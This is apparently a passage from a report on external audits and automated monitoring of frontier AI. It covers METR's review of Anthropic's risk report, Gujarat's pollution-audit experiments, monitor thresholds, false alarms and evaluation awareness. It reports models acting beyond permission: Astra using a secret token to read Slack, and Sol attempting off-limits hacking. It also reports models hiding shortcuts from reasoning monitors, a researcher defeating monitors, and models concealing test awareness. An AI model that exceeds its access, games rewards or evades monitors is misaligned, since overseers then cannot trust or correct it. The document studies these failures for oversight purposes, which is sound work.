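| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; records of computing use; any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
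| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to facilities | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tests of hardware for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its paperwork. She cannot tell whether staff follow the paperwork. At AAL-2 she could catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results if the areas she sampled were typical. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment, but could still miss concealment by a company that had tampered with the monitoring itself. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States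 and China.

By one very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. That is small next to a frontier developer's spending but large for the nonprofits that do much of this work today.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of four grades, as the peak of current practice. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers, and the few with more usually examined a model only once. The group counted an October 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, though the group gave its review only the lowest grade. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought AAL-2 could be practical by the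 middle of 2026.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because an auditor has to know she has seen everything important. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could make large secrets harder to keep by accounting for all of a company's computing power, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

The records that would reassure an auditor are often the ones a competitor would most like to steal. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but current versions are too inefficient to use at scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that keeps the company's and the tester's information secret from each other during a test, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

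Even complete information goes out of date, so the higher levels also require constant monitoring. The simplest way is to station auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if developers and others soon began investing heavily in the necessary tools.

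### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic writes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions were necessary. Anthropic released the report with METR's review and an internal review, as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy.

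In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had an unredacted version, dated 11 February, and received a revised one on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the revised version, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research. A model that could do scientific research by itself might advance AI development or weapons research faster than people could manage the dangers. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

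METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened next. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a nonpublic document that included the survey questions, and the team could put its own questions to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR found several problems:

- The most cautious answer available to the main question was that the model had a less than 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer.
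- Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with colleagues whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
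- A model need not replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If it ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, AI progress could still accelerate greatly.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low. METR's own tests supported the low risk estimate, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. An auditor examining a model before release would have no such record. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

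METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it prepared a second version of the review that assumed the correction. METR (2026) published both versions in May. In the second version, METR still judged the evidence inadequate, because correcting the account did not improve the survey itself.

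Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication entirely. It did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Anthropic's decision not to block a critical review is encouraging, but readers cannot know how many unannounced reviews, if any, developers have blocked.

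### Audits inside the developers

METR has also begun to examine how companies use AI themselves. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The assessment was broader than a review of a single model but covered only one month. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

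In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. An evaluator with access only to the public product could not have run this test.

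OpenAI has let outsiders see some of its reasoning too. According to Brundage and colleagues, it showed outside experts early drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and asked for criticism. It also privately told METR what it expected from its future models, and METR used this information in its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

These engagements depend on someone requesting them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the commentator thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should next time.

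### What Europe and California ask for

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to independent outside evaluation of their models, including after release. Brundage and colleagues note that the commitment does not apply if a developer cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception could matter, because they estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but European authorities presume that developers that sign and comply are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

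California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since created similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

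Neither kind of rule gives an auditor much to measure a company against. According to Brundage and colleagues, existing regulations generally require developers to have a safety policy but set few standards for its contents. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its policy perfectly even if nobody outside the company had decided whether the policy was good enough.

Governments could also require audits before they buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a compromise between a general mandate and inaction. The requirement would not apply to a developer that sells nothing to governments, or to one that keeps its most capable model for internal use.

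### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Organisations that assess AI models get most of their funding from philanthropy and from developers' payments. Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but they may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. Philanthropic funding does not entirely solve this, because an auditor who takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to access the next model.

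Other professions limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, often to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. Experts are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares, require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs, and make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

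A more thorough reform would stop developers from paying their own auditors. Insurers could pay for audits, and they would want accurate ones because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. A regulator could pay from a common fund, or the industry could finance audits through a levy. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any of these models because there is so little evidence on how they work. Some of that evidence comes from an experiment on factories in western India.

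### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

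Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

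To test how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), but the engineers found that 59% did.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
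| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. So the incentives changed how firms behaved, and the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

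About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the board punished violations. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

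The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of it, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised.

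Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, and each plant pays a fixed price.

### More inspections, little change

The same researchers ran a second experiment with the board at about the same time, on government inspections. The experiment, described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, covered 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, of which 481 received extra inspections and 479 served as a comparison. Each plant in the first group was sure of one inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, and inspections more than doubled. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, so the board could not choose which plants got them.

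*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that extra, randomly assigned inspections raised compliance only slightly. The researchers think these inspections went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it suspected most up to ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters, which were the plants the board punished severely. Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

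The board was willing to act. In the earlier paper, Duflo and colleagues linked about 8,600 inspections of the audited plants to nearly 4,300 warnings or penalties. But many of the extra inspections found violations that were unlikely to bring a heavy penalty, which gave plants little reason to change.

The engineers' random checks worked well in the first experiment because they were meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors could not predict which readings the engineers would repeat, so they had to take care with all of them. Inspectors looking for the worst polluters do better to follow their suspicions than to check at random.

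### How far Gujarat is a guide to AI

AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest. A frontier developer usually chooses its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did, and may also control what the auditor sees and publishes. The plants could not control publication, because their auditors' reports went to the pollution control board. But Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work, while an organisation like METR depends on its reputation for finding problems. There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results on anything like the scale that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

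Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served several hundred similar plants. AI has only a handful of specialist organisations, and one that is good at detecting deception may know little about biological weapons. A regulator could still choose the auditor from a short list of qualified organisations, so that the developer could not pick the most lenient.

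Repeat checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. If the developer gave a second team the same access, that team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as one way an oversight body could inspect auditors' work. But while the engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, no comparable instrument measures a company's safety culture or the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. Two careful, honest auditors could disagree about those.

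The biggest difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's board could cut off a plant's electricity, and even there honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced the harshest penalties. An AI auditor usually reports to the company it audits. If developers adopted Gujarat's rules on pay and assignment but faced no consequences for a bad report, reports would most likely become more accurate but behaviour would change little, except where a problem was cheap to fix or customers and insurers would not tolerate it.

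The inspection study also suggests that AI auditors should be free to look where they suspect trouble. Because METR could ask follow-up questions about five employees, it learned that Anthropic had misreported its survey. If a contract had fixed the questions in advance, METR might not have found out.

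## Automated monitors of AI systems

An automated monitor can review everything an AI model does while it works, whereas an external auditor samples a developer's records over weeks or months. Companies increasingly use models as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, often with no employee watching each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. A user asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour. In real use, the flag would help only if it reached someone who could cancel the token or stop the agent.

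### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read a model's actions, such as the commands it runs, and its outputs, such as the answer it gives a user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor may read this "chain of thought" too. An activation classifier is a monitor that looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity, rather than in text, as the model runs.

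A monitor can detect many dangers from a model's actions alone. If a model deletes a customer's database, the command is in the log. But if a model does badly on a safety experiment, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose or lacked the skill, while its reasoning might.

OpenAI tested how much reading Astra's reasoning helps a monitor. A second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem, and OpenAI compared the answers with the truth. OpenAI gave the second model only Astra's reasoning in some tests, only its actions and outputs in others, and everything in the rest. The second model did substantially better with the reasoning than with only the actions and outputs.

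A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes tried a shortcut and then undid it, and the monitor misclassified the abandoned shortcut as cheating. In other cases, a monitor given only Astra's reasoning missed the user's approval of an action because the approval came in a message it could not read.

A monitor also cannot use reasoning that a model does not write. Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than Sol, and sometimes writes almost none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, although it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

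### From a suspicion score to a flag

The monitor turns what it reads into a suspicion score. Suppose it scores actions from 0 to 100, giving 10 to deleting a temporary folder, 60 to opening a file of passwords and 95 to sending that file to an unknown address. The developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any action that scores above it. With a threshold of 50, it flags both actions involving the passwords. With a threshold of 80, staff waste less time on engineers who had good reason to open the file, but they aren't alerted until the model tries to send it.

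OpenAI's monitor grades severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. So far the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests.

Checking a model's activity carefully takes a lot of computing power, so a developer may use several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after its models broke into Hugging Face. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat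 safeguards. Even so, monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

A developer must also choose a model to use as the monitor. The most capable one would understand the most, but it might share the faults of the model it checks. The usual alternative is a trusted monitor, which is too weak to cause much harm itself but more likely to miss things, as in Redwood Research's early experiment.

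OpenAI did something similar when it used Sol to judge Astra in its monitoring tests, but Sol is not obviously the more trustworthy model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model stuck on a hard hacking exercise would attack nearby systems that were off limits. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol may still be a reliable monitor, since reading a record gives a model less reason to break rules than a nearly impossible task does. But being older or weaker does not make a model honest, so a developer would need to test its reliability as a monitor separately.

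### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

- real cases flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
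- total flags: about 5,009

About one flag in 557 is real. If reviewers have time to check 200 flags a day and choose them at random, they find 200 × 9 ÷ 5,009, or about 0.36, real cases a day, which is roughly one every three days. The monitor flags nine in ten harmful actions, but the company's staff learn of fewer than one in 25.

The company would need 25 times as many reviewers to read every flag. It could get more out of the reviewers it has by changing which flags reach them:

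| Change | Flags per day | Real cases among them | Real cases found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reviewers choose at random | 5,009 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Reviewers start with the highest scores, and 6 of the 9 real cases are in the top 200 | 5,009 | 9 | 6 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.05% | 509 | 9 | 3.5 |
| A higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.01% but catches only 70% of harmful actions | 107 | 7 | 7 |
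| A second monitor rechecks every flag, keeping 90% of real cases and 2% of false alarms | 108 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Ranking takes almost no effort, but it works only if the monitor scores harmful actions higher than the harmless ones it also flags. Checking the 200 highest-scoring actions each day has the same effect as raising the threshold until only 200 actions a day exceed it.

With the higher threshold, the monitor misses three harmful actions a day instead of one, but reviewers find about 20 times as many as they did with the lower threshold. When staff can read only a small share of the flags, a developer that lowers the threshold to be cautious may find fewer harmful actions.

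The second monitor does best in the table, which helps explain why OpenAI uses several stages. But the 2% figure may be optimistic, because the harmless actions that the first monitor wrongly flagged are the most suspicious-looking ones, and the second monitor may wrongly flag them too.

A monitor can do well on a test and still swamp its reviewers with false alarms. OpenAI scores monitors by combining the share of misbehaviour they catch with the share of good behaviour they clear. If we multiply the two, the monitor in this example scores 0.9 × 0.995, or almost 0.9 out of 1, even though 99.8% of its flags are false alarms. The score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is in real work.

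OpenAI's simulation gives some idea of actual flag rates. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) at severity 3, compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It flagged another 13.62% of Astra's turns at severity 1 or 2. At a million tasks a day, Astra would generate about 630 serious flags and 136,000 minor ones. Nobody could read all the minor flags, but a developer could count them to see which kinds of misbehaviour are becoming more common.

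Better behaviour may not explain all of the drop in serious flags from Sol to Astra. The monitor may have missed more, because Astra writes less reasoning for it to read. Astra also showed signs of recognising the simulation more often than Sol did. But Astra also did better in the hacking exercise, which measured what the models tried to do, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

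### Reporting or blocking

Some monitors only report what they find, which can be too late to prevent harm, while others also pause the action until someone has reviewed it. In the sabotage risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) listed offline monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, as a safeguard. An offline monitor reads records of work already done, so it can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour or help staff repair the damage, but it cannot prevent the first harmful action. The same report lists monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a company's code. A flag on a pull request can come in time to stop the change if nobody has merged it yet.

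A monitor can alert staff while the model is still working. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity inside the company. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

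This rule gives the monitor some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because the activity should stop if staff are unsure. Staff could no longer let suspicious activity continue merely by linking it to an evaluation, as OpenAI staff did in June. But if each step takes the full half hour, the agent can keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is long enough to copy a lot of data.

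OpenAI's monitor for customers automatically stops a task when it detects potentially unauthorised behaviour by Astra. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but tasks run through the company's API end there. Asking the user is quick, and the user often knows whether the action was intended. But users want their tasks finished and may approve an action that mainly endangers someone else.

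False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor blocks actions. In the earlier example, a blocking monitor would interrupt about 5,000 harmless actions a day to stop nine harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful action matters more than avoiding about 556 interruptions. Preventing a system from sending out passwords or deleting backups could easily justify that many interruptions, but preventing it from overstating a test result probably would not. A developer could therefore block flagged actions that are hard to undo and only report the rest.

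False alarms are most likely to interrupt long tasks. If a monitor has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless action, independently of the others, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once. OpenAI warned that its checks might stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

### Which work the monitor covers

Even an accurate monitor cannot detect problems in work it does not cover. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or experiment in which a model could use tools such as a web browser.

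The Hugging Face break-in showed the consequences of that choice. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to the research in which the break-in happened.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. It now requires monitoring of all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended this requirement to all other work in which Astra uses tools. When it released Astra in September, it applied similar monitoring to customers' use.

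### Why developers keep the verdict out of training

When a developer catches a model cheating, the obvious response is to have the monitor read the model's reasoning during training and lower the model's reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Training reinforces whichever earns more reward, and cheating silently may earn more because the model keeps the benefit of the shortcut.

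*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google sells.

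Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so someone who read only its reasoning might have thought that cheating was declining slightly. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

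In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Dragan and Popa gave the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Here the monitor's lack of power keeps its evidence honest, much as managers may tell a board more if it cannot overrule them.

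Developers can still penalise bad actions, and they can use a monitor's flags to find and fix the training tasks that reward cheating. But some of the same pressure may remain. If a developer discards each version of a model that triggers too many flags and keeps the first one that doesn't, it may select either a model that misbehaves less or one that is harder for the monitor to read.

A blocking monitor could also create this pressure if a developer used it during training. If a blocked action made the model fail its task and lose its reward, the model would learn to avoid flags, perhaps by writing less. Blocking a customer's task does not have this effect unless the developer later trains the model on the record.

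Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training may not be enough to preserve a model's reasoning as evidence. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became better at controlling what it wrote as training went on. The company is still investigating why.

### How a monitor differs from a human observer

An automated monitor's influence depends entirely on who receives its flags and what they are willing to stop. If its flags go to an inbox that nobody reads, it will keep sending them there. It cannot brief superiors, as a government tester can when her warning has no effect, and it cannot refuse to sign a report or resign, as an auditor can.

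Unlike a person, a monitor can check every action at any hour and has no career or future contract to protect. But the developer sets its threshold and has commercial reasons to keep interruptions down. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That is reasonable, since false alarms disrupt legitimate work, but OpenAI will hear more about false alarms than about missed harms, because customers complain when a monitor stops their work for no reason, while a harmful action that it misses may go unnoticed.

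Because an automated monitor checks the model and not the company, people outside the company may not know if the developer switches the monitor off or stops responding to its alerts.

An external auditor could run a drill to test both the monitor and the people who receive its flags. She could have an agent attempt a harmless imitation of data theft without telling the staff on duty, and then time how long they take to stop it.

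## How a clean result creates false assurance

If the staff on duty stop the imitation data theft within five minutes, the developer can truthfully tell customers that its monitoring passed an independent test. A customer may then assume that the same staff would stop a different kind of attack, by a newer model, at three in the morning. The auditor made no mistake, but she tested none of those conditions, so her result does not support that assumption.

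### An earlier version or an earlier date

Outside testers often examine a model that its developer is still changing. In one assessment listed in its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research tested a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.4, a version saved late in training, for deception and sabotage and found low rates of both. The released model was probably similar, but further training can change how a model behaves, and people who hear only the result may not know that the tested and released versions differed.

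Safeguards can also make the model that evaluators score differ from the product customers use. Claude Fable 5's filters block some requests, which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of tasks when the firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch. Some evaluators tried to score Fable 5 alone, while others scored it with the refusals and substitutions that customers would see. Both methods are reasonable, but a score from one can mislead a reader who wants the other.

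A conclusion can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people learn something new. Anthropic used to rate the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its wishes as "very low", and METR agreed when it reviewed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A customer still relying on the earlier rating would have been more confident than Anthropic was.

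### Tests too weak to find the fault

If a tester counts each refusal as a failure, a capable model can look harmless. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI avoids this in some tests of GPT-6 Astra by counting refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 200 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1.5%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 15,000 incidents daily.

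This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial. Apollo had early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the outcome from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It could have reported a clean result, which would have reassured many readers.

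Anthropic had also withheld full results for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or attempt murder. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that Haiku often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the model's behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

The problem has continued in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 commented significantly more often than earlier models on being tested. That month it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

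A falling rate of such remarks is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it recognised. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6, which scored better than its predecessor on this measure. The company warned, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, that other evidence about the model's awareness confounded the result.

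In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell tests from real use and, separately, whether the models were inclined to ask if they were in a test. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so they had less evidence about what GPT-5 had noticed.

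A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with requests they saw as tests of capability. Awareness could therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is in ordinary use. The paper recommends reporting how models interpret a test instead of giving a single rate of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments on 37 open models, similarly concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

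In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Of the 200 clean runs, only those in which it did not recognise the test would then be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real.

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Runs that provide evidence | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1.5% |
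| 43% | 114 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

Apollo found that GPT-5.5 said it recognised 43% of its tests as tests. A clean result at that rate is weaker evidence but still useful. It becomes almost worthless if the model also recognises most of the other tests without saying so, and nobody can yet reliably measure how often that happens.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows how these doubts can get lost. It cited the hacking exercise, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. An outside critic, in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, gave evaluation awareness as one reason to doubt the result. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its system card to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That fairly describes what the test can support, but people who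 had read only the announcement would have missed it.

### New York's hiring audits

Companies can often choose which tests to run on the AI models they use. New York City's Local Law 144 has given researchers an unusual chance to see what companies do with that freedom. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, post a summary online, and tell applicants about the tool. It sets no limit on how biased a tool can be.

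The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. In some of the audits that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those results could not show how the tool treats real people. Even audits based on real applicants could combine records from several employers, so an employer could post an audit that contained little or no data from its own hiring.

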